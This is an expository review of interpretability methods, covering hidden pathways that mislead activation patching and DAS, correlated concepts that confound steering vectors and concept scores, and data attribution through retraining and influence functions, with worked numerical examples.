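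For the three types of pathway that push single units out of range, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These are the easy cases, because HPC tests for out-of-range units. For silent pathways, it also nearly repeats the procedure that defines the right answer, since forcing the planted units back to zero switches them off.

HPC mostly failed on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on the verb task but only 0.54 on the gender task. A check of each unit's range does not flag a new combination of ordinary values, such as $H_1 = +1$, $H_2 = -1$ in the earlier network with two identical hidden units.

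A second version of HPC first moves each later layer's activity towards combinations found in similar natural runs. It raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen. On the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so it isn't a general solution.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the modified models. For the three types that push single units out of range, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin.

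| Model | Gender task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

High accuracy on the gender task was therefore almost no evidence about how these models normally choose a pronoun. In-range pathways accounted for fewer of the successes on that task, between 6% and 25%. On the verb task, GPT-2's normal signal is strong, and DAS mostly used it. DAS follows whatever reduces its error fastest, so the result depends on how easy the shortcut is to use compared with the normal mechanism. The percentages don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because the experimenters chose how strong to make the shortcuts.

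They also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. Even without access to the main known signal, it succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples when pathways of the same three types were present. In 76% to 100% of those successes, the effect ran mainly through the planted pathways.

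In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers largely fixed the unrestricted search. On the gender task, the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, because it can steer DAS towards the normal mechanism only if the search can reach that mechanism. With the penalty, the restricted search succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

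### How common the problem is in ordinary models

Liu and Chen looked for natural hidden pathways by running the same kinds of intervention on the unmodified models and flagging any success with an HPC above 1. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Results from the restricted search varied more across models and tasks. When the search had to avoid only the direction of greatest natural variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B. None of these successes looked suspect, probably because the normal signal extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same search on the verb task produced 154 successes, of which 49 (about 32%) looked suspect. When the search excluded the four directions of greatest variation,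 47 of 155 successes looked suspect. The suspect share was 12% to 14% on the gender task and zero on the IOI task.

All the suspect cases in Qwen came from patches at the last token in layer 20. In these cases, the patch drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Self-repair in later layers can also make the lost margin an unreliable measure of how much the answer depended on those neurons.

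To see what the check could have missed, they applied the same threshold to the planted pathways. It flagged between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when none did. The low figures in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons being far out of range, but they provide very little evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values. In Pythia-6.9B, the check flagged only about 1 of 1,182 successes that worked through planted in-range pathways. At that rate, it would have flagged about two of the 2,232 restricted successes even if all of them had worked that way.

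HPC also examines only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only about half of the later MLP layers. It could therefore miss a route through attention or another position.

The survey also does not test the prediction that most worried Makelov and colleagues. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where misleading directions should be less common, rather than the hidden layers of MLPs. A misleading direction inside an MLP may also write a familiar signal into the stream, leaving every later neuron within its normal range. To test the prediction, someone would have to run DAS inside the MLPs of many models and repeat the comparisons from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the whole activation and with the ignored part removed.

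## Correlated concepts inherited from training data

An intervention can work through a network's normal mechanism and still be mislabeled. Researchers can set an activation exactly, but few care about the number itself. They want to know what happens when a text becomes more positive, or when the person in it is a woman. The network's code has no variable for sentiment or gender, so researchers have to infer that a change in activations is a change in one of these concepts. Because each concept occurs together with many others in the world that produced the text, this inference can reintroduce the confounding that the intervention removed.

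### Pushing one concept and moving another

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a network reads film reviews. Let $s$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $t$ be +1 for a comedy and −1 for a horror film. The network stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions, $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$h = s\,e_1 + t\,e_2.$$

The researcher has 100 reviews, in which comedies mostly do well and horror films mostly do badly.

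| | Comedy ($t=+1$) | Horror ($t=-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ($s=+1$) | 45 | 5 |
| Negative ($s=-1$) | 5 | 45 |

The correlation between $s$ and $t$ is 0.8. To find a direction for sentiment, the researcher subtracts the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones. The positive reviews average $(1, 0.8)$, because $(45-5)/50 = 0.8$, and the negative ones average $(-1, -0.8)$. The difference, $(2, 1.6)$, is proportional to $(1, 0.8)$, so moving an activation in this direction changes the genre almost as much as the sentiment.

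If the output is $Y = t$, it depends only on genre. Adding the difference to a negative horror review moves the activation from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 0.6)$ and the output from −1 to 0.6. Changing only the sentiment would move the activation to $(1, -1)$ and leave the output at −1. A researcher who trusted the vector's label would therefore wrongly conclude that the output responds to sentiment.

The rise of 1.6 is also the gap between the average outputs for positive and negative reviews in the original data. This is true of any output that is a linear function of the activations. If $Y = w^\top h$, adding the difference between the two averages changes the output by

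$$w^\top(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s=+1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s=-1].$$

The researcher has intervened on the activations and obtained the same number that an observer could have computed without intervening.

Training a linear classifier to read $s$ from $h$ works better in this example, because the first coordinate alone determines $s$. Real activations are noisier. If each coordinate also contained random noise with the same variance as the signal, the best linear predictor of $s$ would also put weight on the genre, because genre is evidence about $s$, and would point along $(1, 0.59)$.

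### The causal concept effect

To ask whether the output depends on sentiment, one has to change the sentiment of the review and nothing else. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, made this an explicit estimand for image classifiers. The causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

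where $I$ is the image and $g$ is the process that turns concepts into images. The intervention takes place in $g$, before the network receives any input. In one of their examples, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in a set of photographs. To measure the effect of cars on the label "bicycle", a researcher would edit out the cars and run the classifier again.

They tested the idea on a network that classified images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. The bar was red or green, and they could change its color exactly. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore color, so the true effect of color was zero. TCAV, a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds a direction for a concept and reports the share of a class's images whose class score would rise after a small push along it. It gave color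 a score of 1.0, the maximum. In the film example, pushing any review along $(1, 0.8)$ raises its comedy score, so sentiment would score 1.0 too.

The table compares the true effect of color with the plain difference in predictions between red and green bars, and with TCAV.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
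| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correlation in the training data can mislead the researcher without affecting the network, as in the first row, or it can lead the network to rely on the wrong concept, as in the last row. TCAV does not distinguish these two cases. It gave the same score of 1.0 to a network that did not use color and to one in which color had an effect of 0.58.

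The definition assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. It also requires a way to make the edited images. For real photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate them, and they warn that it can learn the same correlations, producing cars when asked for bicycles. On the bars, where they knew the true effect was 0.58, one version of this method estimated 0.59 and another 0.30. Someone who has the classifier's weights but can't produce the right pair of images is no better off here than a user who can only submit pictures and read the labels.

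### Where the correlation comes from

In the film example, the network represents sentiment and genre separately, and the two are correlated only in the researcher's sample. Weighting the four cells of the table equally gives a difference of $(2, 0)$, which reflects only sentiment. The same adjustment corrected the comparison of pedestrians.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, created this situation on purpose. They trained an image classifier on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on photographs to which they had added a microscope lens, an artefact absent from its training data. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The classifier did not change, so only the test images can explain the rise. Their own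 method divides a layer's variation among all the concepts at once, and it kept the lens's importance below 1% in the last two layers. It assigns variation shared by two concepts to the stronger contributor, which avoids such false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the network uses.

The concepts can also overlap inside the network. Suppose that $h = s\,a_1 + t\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are not perpendicular. Training data can produce this arrangement. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in internet texts. They found that correlations between words shaped how the networks arranged them, producing clusters of related meaning. As long as $a_1$ and $a_2$ are not parallel, researchers can still recover $a_1$ from balanced examples. Whether the network keeps the concepts separate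 when it uses them depends on the later layers. If those layers read genre in a way that ignores $a_1$, changing sentiment does not affect the genre reading. If they read genre along $a_2$, changing sentiment also changes the genre reading, and the experiment correctly detects a property of the network.

Finally, training may have given the network one variable for both concepts, for example if every comedy in the training data had a good review. The activation is then $h = c\,e_1$, where $c$ is a single number. As with the short polite requests earlier, running bad reviews of comedies would show which value $c$ takes, but no value of $c$ means "positive" without also meaning "comedy". Joshi and colleagues argue similarly in their position paper that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data will recover either one separately. An experiment on the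 trained network can't create a separate variable for each concept, although retraining on different data might.

A researcher can often tell these situations apart by finding some of the rare combinations and plotting the four average activations. In the film example, the four points form a square. If the network stores the concepts along overlapping directions, the points form a slanted parallelogram, and if it has only one variable, they fall on a line. This test applies to one layer at a time and assumes that the network processes the rare combinations in its usual way.

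### Beards, neckties and mathematics

Similar estimated directions for two concepts are weak evidence that the network stores them together. In the film example, the estimated directions for sentiment and genre are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, even though the network stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions.

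Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and the directions estimated for them were similar. When the researchers added the necktie direction to an image generator's internal representation, the people in the pictures gained neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. After the researchers made the directions perpendicular, the necktie appeared with much less change to anything else. The generator therefore didn't have a single variable for all of these attributes. The comparison rests on example pictures rather than a count, and it doesn't show whether the original mixture came from the photographs used to find the direction or from the way the generator stores the attributes.

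Language models show similar side effects. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) built vectors for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. It reports that, on prompts with no mathematical concept, moderate steering moved the intended concept in the right direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model. Specificity was much worse. When the experimenters steered a general concept on texts about one of its special cases, the general concept's median rank among the 136 concepts, ordered by how far each moved, was only 17th to 48th.

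Better-balanced data don't always prevent steering one concept from changing others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered single concepts using sparse autoencoder features. This also changed the scores of other concepts, whether the concepts had a low or high correlation in the autoencoder's training data. The overlap that remains when the correlation is low must come from the language model or the method.

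### A vector that changes the answer's label

Sometimes the correlated concept is the answer itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"), as "Alice is married to Bob" conflicts with "Alice is married to Alice". The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailment items right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

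To repair this, they computed a steering vector from the difference between the average activations on items the model got right and items it got wrong. Adding the vector in a late layer, only on contradiction items, raised accuracy on those items from 0% to 100%. But success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the two kinds of item, so the vector could just as well encode which label to give, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model's reasoning was repaired.

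Yuan and Vlachos separated these explanations by adding the vector while the model classified 500 entailment items, a type it already handled. A real improvement in reasoning should not change those answers. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called 298 of the 500 items contradictions.

Other checks support this conclusion. Adding the vector only at the final label's position gave 100% recovery, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the label gave none. On three other reasoning tests, raising the logit of the desired label produced exactly the same accuracy as steering. This match is less informative than it sounds, because two interventions that each force a constant answer always have equal accuracy. A vector computed after shuffling the success and failure labels also "repaired" every contradiction, so the recovery by itself is no evidence that the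 original vector captured anything about reasoning.

The published formula subtracts the failures from the successes, which should give a vector pointing from contradictions towards entailments. Adding it produced more contradictions instead, and this remains unexplained. The discrepancy affects which label the vector favors, but the claim that the vector repaired the reasoning is still unsupported.

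Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures across the two kinds of item, but they did not test this. The label would cancel out in a balanced sample, because success means answering "entailment" on one kind and "contradiction" on the other. This model can't provide such a sample, since it never got a contradiction right. This is the positivity problem again, and the researcher would need different prompts or a different model. Yuan and Vlachos also suggest removing the part of the vector that directly raises or lowers the label logits, but later layers could still turn the rest of the vector into a label.

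### Removing a concept the model can infer

Correlated concepts can also hide an effect. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured which facts in a question influence a model's answer by having GPT-4o rewrite the question without one of them. One question asks the model to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, "is noted to be anorexic", insists she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Deleting the statement about anorexia barely changed the answers of any of the three models tested. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the KL divergence between the answers before and after the deletion was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for deleting the statement that the patient was alert and oriented.

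One would expect the eating disorder to affect the choice of treatment for it. Matton and colleagues suspect the models inferred the disorder from the refused meals and the patient's remarks about her weight. If so, the diagnosis and the other clues act like the two inputs of the OR network, where removing either one leaves the output unchanged. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers removed only one concept at a time.

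They consider replacing a concept safer than removing it. If a prompt no longer states someone's race, a model may guess it from the name. If the prompt states a different race, the model can use the stated value. But when other clues contradict the new value, the model may respond to the contradiction.

Removing all the related clues together would test the hypothesis, just as removing heads in groups tests for backups. If this also has little effect, the model probably wasn't using the diagnosis. A large effect could be attributed only to the group as a whole, and dividing it among the clues would require testing the intermediate combinations too.

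### What it takes to separate concepts

The most direct remedy is to use balanced pairs, in which one concept changes and the others stay the same. This works if the researcher knows which other concepts matter and can construct the pairs. Adjustment in an observational study has the same weakness, because researchers can balance only what they thought to record. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that differences in topic, style or length can remain even after explicit balancing. Its method compares several classes of text and suppresses the variation they share. An unwanted feature that occurs only with the target concept would presumably remain, because the other classes don't share it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found that different prompt formats give different directions for the same behavior.

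Orthogonalisation, which makes the directions for different concepts perpendicular, needs labels for the concepts but no balanced pairs. The result depends on the method used. In the film example, a researcher might take the estimated sentiment direction $(1, 0.8)$ and subtract its component along the estimated genre direction $(0.8, 1)$. This gives a direction proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. Pushing along it makes a review more positive but also more like a review of a horror film, so the confounding is still there with its sign reversed. Rotating both estimated directions apart by equal angles instead gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. These are correct, but only because this network stores the concepts at right angles; if it didn't, at least one of the two perpendicular directions would be wrong.

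Erogullari and colleagues turn all the directions together. They add a penalty to the objective that finds them,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is one concept's direction, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular and of length 1. With $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, the directions became almost perpendicular and still identified their concepts about as well as before on average. Larger values made them much worse. The average also hides losses for some concepts, the largest being for "young".

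They tested the remedy with a planted correlation, stamping a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box in half of the dated pictures and a tenth of the rest. A classifier learned to use the date as a sign of blond hair. Removing the ordinary date direction from its activations slightly improved accuracy on dated pictures but sharply reduced it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular version gave good accuracy on both. This is better evidence than the necktie example because the experimenters knew what they had planted. But a date and a box are visually unrelated, so it is reasonable to assume their directions are perpendicular. That assumption may not hold for a beard and a moustache.

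Causal representation learning approaches the problem from the other side, by asking which assumptions guarantee that an analysis recovers the separate concepts. It treats the concepts as hidden variables that generate the data and usually needs data in which different concepts have changed. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove such a guarantee for pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Their method takes the difference between the two activations and looks for axes that describe each difference with as few nonzero numbers as possible. The guarantee requires that:

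- the activations encode the concepts linearly;
- different combinations of changes produce different changes in activation, so the activation has at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts;
- the changes vary enough to cover every direction in the space of concepts;
- no two concepts always change together;
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with the first four conditions, because some pairs of reviews differ only in sentiment and others only in genre. The film example still violates the last condition because its concepts take only two values. Describing the difference between two randomly drawn reviews along the true axes takes 1.00 nonzero numbers on average. Replacing the genre axis with the diagonal $(1, 1)$ reduces this to 0.69, because the most common difference is a change in both concepts at once, which the diagonal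 describes with one number. The search for the simplest description would therefore choose an axis that mixes sentiment with genre. If the changes varied continuously in size, the joint changes would not all lie along one diagonal, and the diagonal would lose this advantage.

In a test with two correlated concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the features found by this method had a correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.58 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a linear probe trained with labels. The pairs in that test each differed in at most one concept, so they supplied the contrasts that the correlation had made rare. On more realistic data the labelled probe did better, with 1.00 against 0.71 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.90 against 0.62 for refusal. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only concepts that change within some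 pair, and it doesn't determine their order or scale. A person still has to examine each axis and name it.

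## What retraining adds, and what it still leaves open

Retraining on different data might separate concepts that a network has merged. It is also the way to find out where a behavior came from. Patching attention head L9H9 shows how GPT-2 small gets from a sentence about Mary and John to the word "Mary", but it doesn't show which training texts gave rise to a head that copies names.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, separate these two questions: why a model did something on a given input, and why it developed that behavior at all. In symbols, a training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ and a seed $s$ into weights $\theta = A(D, s)$. The seed fixes what the software would otherwise choose at random, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Patching leaves $\theta$ alone and sets an activation. To find out where a behavior $\phi$ came from,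 the researcher sets the data instead and measures

$$\phi(A(D', s)) - \phi(A(D, s)),$$

where $D'$ is the altered dataset. Everything downstream of the data recomputes, including every weight.

### Editing the data and training again

Training a language model from scratch for every such question is too expensive for most researchers. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method that repeats only a short stretch of training. It requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training, and the training data in their original order.

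1. The researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behavior at some checkpoint, such as facts that it gets right there for the first time.
2. The researcher searches the data between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that might be responsible.
3. The researcher edits or replaces those documents, returns to the previous checkpoint and trains again over the altered stretch. The new model is then compared with one retrained on the unaltered stretch.

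They applied the recipe to OLMo 2, an open family of language models, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One experiment tested simple facts, such as "The capital city of France is Paris". When they replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact, such as France and Paris, the models learned fewer of the facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed learning completely, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results.

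Exam-style questions often lack a pair of names to search for, so for these they replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and its answer. They used two search methods, one comparing keywords and the other comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The table gives accuracy on questions that the model had just learned. The baseline is between 25% and 28%.

| Questions | Model | Data unaltered | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
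|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Adding documents worked too. Moving documents that matched keywords forward from the next stretch of training data raised the 7B model's accuracy from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ questions it had not yet learned.

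Nadkarni and colleagues chose only questions that the original checkpoint answered correctly, so an exact rerun would score 100%. The reruns in the "data unaltered" column got between 10% and 22% of the questions wrong, although they used the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from spreading the training over many processors. A researcher who compared the edited SciQ run of the 7B model with the original checkpoint would therefore overstate the edit's effect, reporting a fall of 49 points when the edit accounts for only 30.

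It is also hard to say exactly what the edit removed. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge a sample of the matched documents. Depending on the dataset and search method, only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, while 40% to 92% were about a related topic. Replacing these documents with other text therefore removed statements of the fact along with a lot of surrounding vocabulary and subject matter.

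Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on gender bias changed less at once. The models had to identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions, which altered at most 0.7% of the tokens, and this performance gap shrank in both models. They did not check whether each pronoun referred to the profession, so the result concerns pronouns and professions that occur in the same document.

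### Thirty-two runs that differ in one row

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) eliminated the noise between reruns and changed far less of the data. They trained 32 models of GPT-2 small's size from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds with four runs each. Each run took 9,536 steps, and each step updated the weights using a batch of 256 rows of text.

At step 200, when the size of the adjustments reached its peak, the researchers replaced one row of the batch in three of the four runs. The new row contained one of three passages, each 194 tokens long:

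- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training text;
- an invented account of Gizmo Harrington, supposedly the Beatles' session pianist, whose name never occurs there;
- random keyboard characters.

The fourth run, the twin, kept its original row. A digital fingerprint of the weights confirmed that all four runs of each seed were bit-for-bit identical just before the change, even on different machines. Training was deterministic from then on, so any later difference between two runs of the same seed is an effect of that row.

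To see whether a model had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard measured its cross-entropy in nats. This is the average of $-\log p$ over the passage's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They compared the run trained on the passage with the run trained on the other account. These two runs differed in only 194 tokens, whereas a run and its twin differed in the whole row of 1,024.

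| Passage | Advantage after 50 steps | Advantage at the end | Smallest advantage the final test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 nats | 0.010 nats | 0.025 nats |
| Nicol (true) | 0.044 nats | −0.009 nats | 0.079 nats |

After 50 steps, the model that had read a passage once gave each of the passage's tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than the model that had not. This was true for both passages and in all eight seeds. At the end of training, neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

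The evidence that the model lost what it had learned is stronger for Harrington than for Nicol. The final test would very probably have detected the Harrington advantage if it had stayed at 0.039 nats, but could not reliably have detected the Nicol advantage even if it had stayed at 0.044 nats. Speck and Shepard added these measurements after planning the study. Their preregistered comparison used a different outcome, described below, and showed no detectable difference between the true and the invented passage.

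The choice of comparison mattered as much as the control over training. At the end, the largest difference from the twin was 0.052 nats, in the same direction in all eight seeds, and it came from a model scored on a passage it had never seen. Someone who compared each run only with its twin could have mistaken this shared drift for memory.

### When to measure, and how many seeds

The size of a training example's effect changes as training continues. Ten steps after the new row, the runs' training losses differed from their twins' by about 0.00007. By step 300 the difference had grown to about 0.01, and at the end it was about 0.0015. In *Rewriting History*, the retrained stretches lasted 150 to 500 steps and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiments show that the documents affected what the model knew at that moment. The rest of training might have taught the model the same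 facts anyway, but nobody retrained far enough to find out.

After 50 steps, the weights of a run and its twin had barely diverged, but by the end the distance between them was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights as far as the prose did, so the distance doesn't indicate what the row contained. Speck and Shepard also averaged the weights of a run and its twin in various proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the losses of the two runs. This rise, called the loss barrier, was their preregistered outcome, and it was only 3% as high as between runs with different seeds. A large change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that an example had a large influence on what the model does.

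Each pair of runs gives the exact effect of the change for one seed, which solves Holland's fundamental problem for that training run. But the effect can differ for another seed. The detection limits in the table imply that the final Nicol effect had a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats across seeds, around an average close to zero. A researcher with one seed might well have found an effect, in either direction, larger than the one after 50 steps. The row would really have had that effect on that run, but the result would have been almost useless for predicting its effect on the next one.

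Which quantity is the right one depends on the question. Someone investigating why a deployed model behaves badly wants to know what that model would have been without certain data. Someone choosing data for the next model wants the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of any prediction $\hat f$ about a retrained model's output $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f),$$

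where the average is over the randomness of training. No knowledge of the data can reduce the second term, but fixing the seed and making training deterministic reduces it to zero. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers commonly confuse the two questions because both go by the name "data attribution". They add that averaging over seeds is itself a decision to treat the differences between them as noise, when those differences may include different internal mechanisms.

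### One changed row, several changed properties

Speck and Shepard held everything constant except the row, but they could not have told which property of the passage caused an effect. The Nicol passage is true and its subject appears in the training text, while the Harrington passage is false and its subject does not appear there. The passages also differ in wording and rhythm. Speck and Shepard registered the comparison as a test of truth and later described it as a test of whether the subject appears in the training text, and they acknowledge that the design can't separate the two.

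The remedy is to vary the properties separately, for instance by adding false claims about people who appear in the corpus and true claims about people who don't, with several passages of each kind. More seeds would not help, because every seed would receive the same two passages. Speck and Shepard calculate that comparing runs within a seed gained them almost no precision on the loss barrier, so another pair of passages would take as much compute as another seed and would let them generalize beyond one drummer and one pianist.

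### Influence functions as a substitute

Retraining once for every example is out of the question for a large dataset, so researchers estimate the result. The classic tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It asks how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny reduction in one example's weight, and extends that response in a straight line until the example is gone:

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

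Here $z$ is the example, $N$ is the number of examples, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the average of the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. With loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for the last point is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula predicts that removing this point would change the parameter to $4 - 6/5 = 2.8$. Retraining without the point gives 2.5. With a thousand points, the error would be negligible.

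Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that the estimates closely matched real retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point. Neural networks lack this property, and the estimates often match retraining poorly for them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining. First, retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, while the formula stays near the existing one. Second, a term that researchers add to make $H$ invertible also penalizes moving far from the current weights. Third, developers usually stop training early, so continuing without $z$ changes the network partly because it trains for longer. The straight-line approximation and the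 inversion of $H$ caused much smaller errors.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions answer a different question fairly well. They approximate the solution to

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N \sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac1N L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved. In words, how would this network change if we pushed it to do worse on $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they are? In five image classifiers, the influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the answer to that question, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Each comparison involved just 20 deleted examples, so the individual figures are rough. When Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization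 with Influence Functions*, extended the method to large language models, they adopted this reformulated target.

### How newer estimates compare with real retraining

Several recent methods follow the course of training instead of looking only at the finished weights. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through the whole training run to compute the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight given to each training example. To test its predictions, they dropped random 1% subsets of the data and retrained with the same seed. For a small image classifier, the predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because the earlier methods were designed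 to predict the average over seeds, not the result for a single seed.

MAGIC's predictions worsen when 20% of the data is removed, because its linear approximation is inaccurate for large changes. The method also requires the result of training to change smoothly with small changes in the data, which it often doesn't in standard training. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this excludes the earliest data from the analysis.

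In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested estimates for single examples by removing one example from one training step, keeping the rest of the run the same, and comparing the outcome with the prediction. Earlier formulas assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. In their smaller image models, where they studied the error in detail, it grew with the step size and the number of steps remaining. One would therefore trust such an estimate least in cases like Speck and Shepard's row, which entered at peak step size with over 9,000 steps to go.

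Redundancy causes trouble here, as it does for attention heads. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, a standard method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A low score for one of those 50 may be correct, since removing that document alone might change nothing. But ranking irrelevant documents above it doesn't help someone find out where the fact came from.

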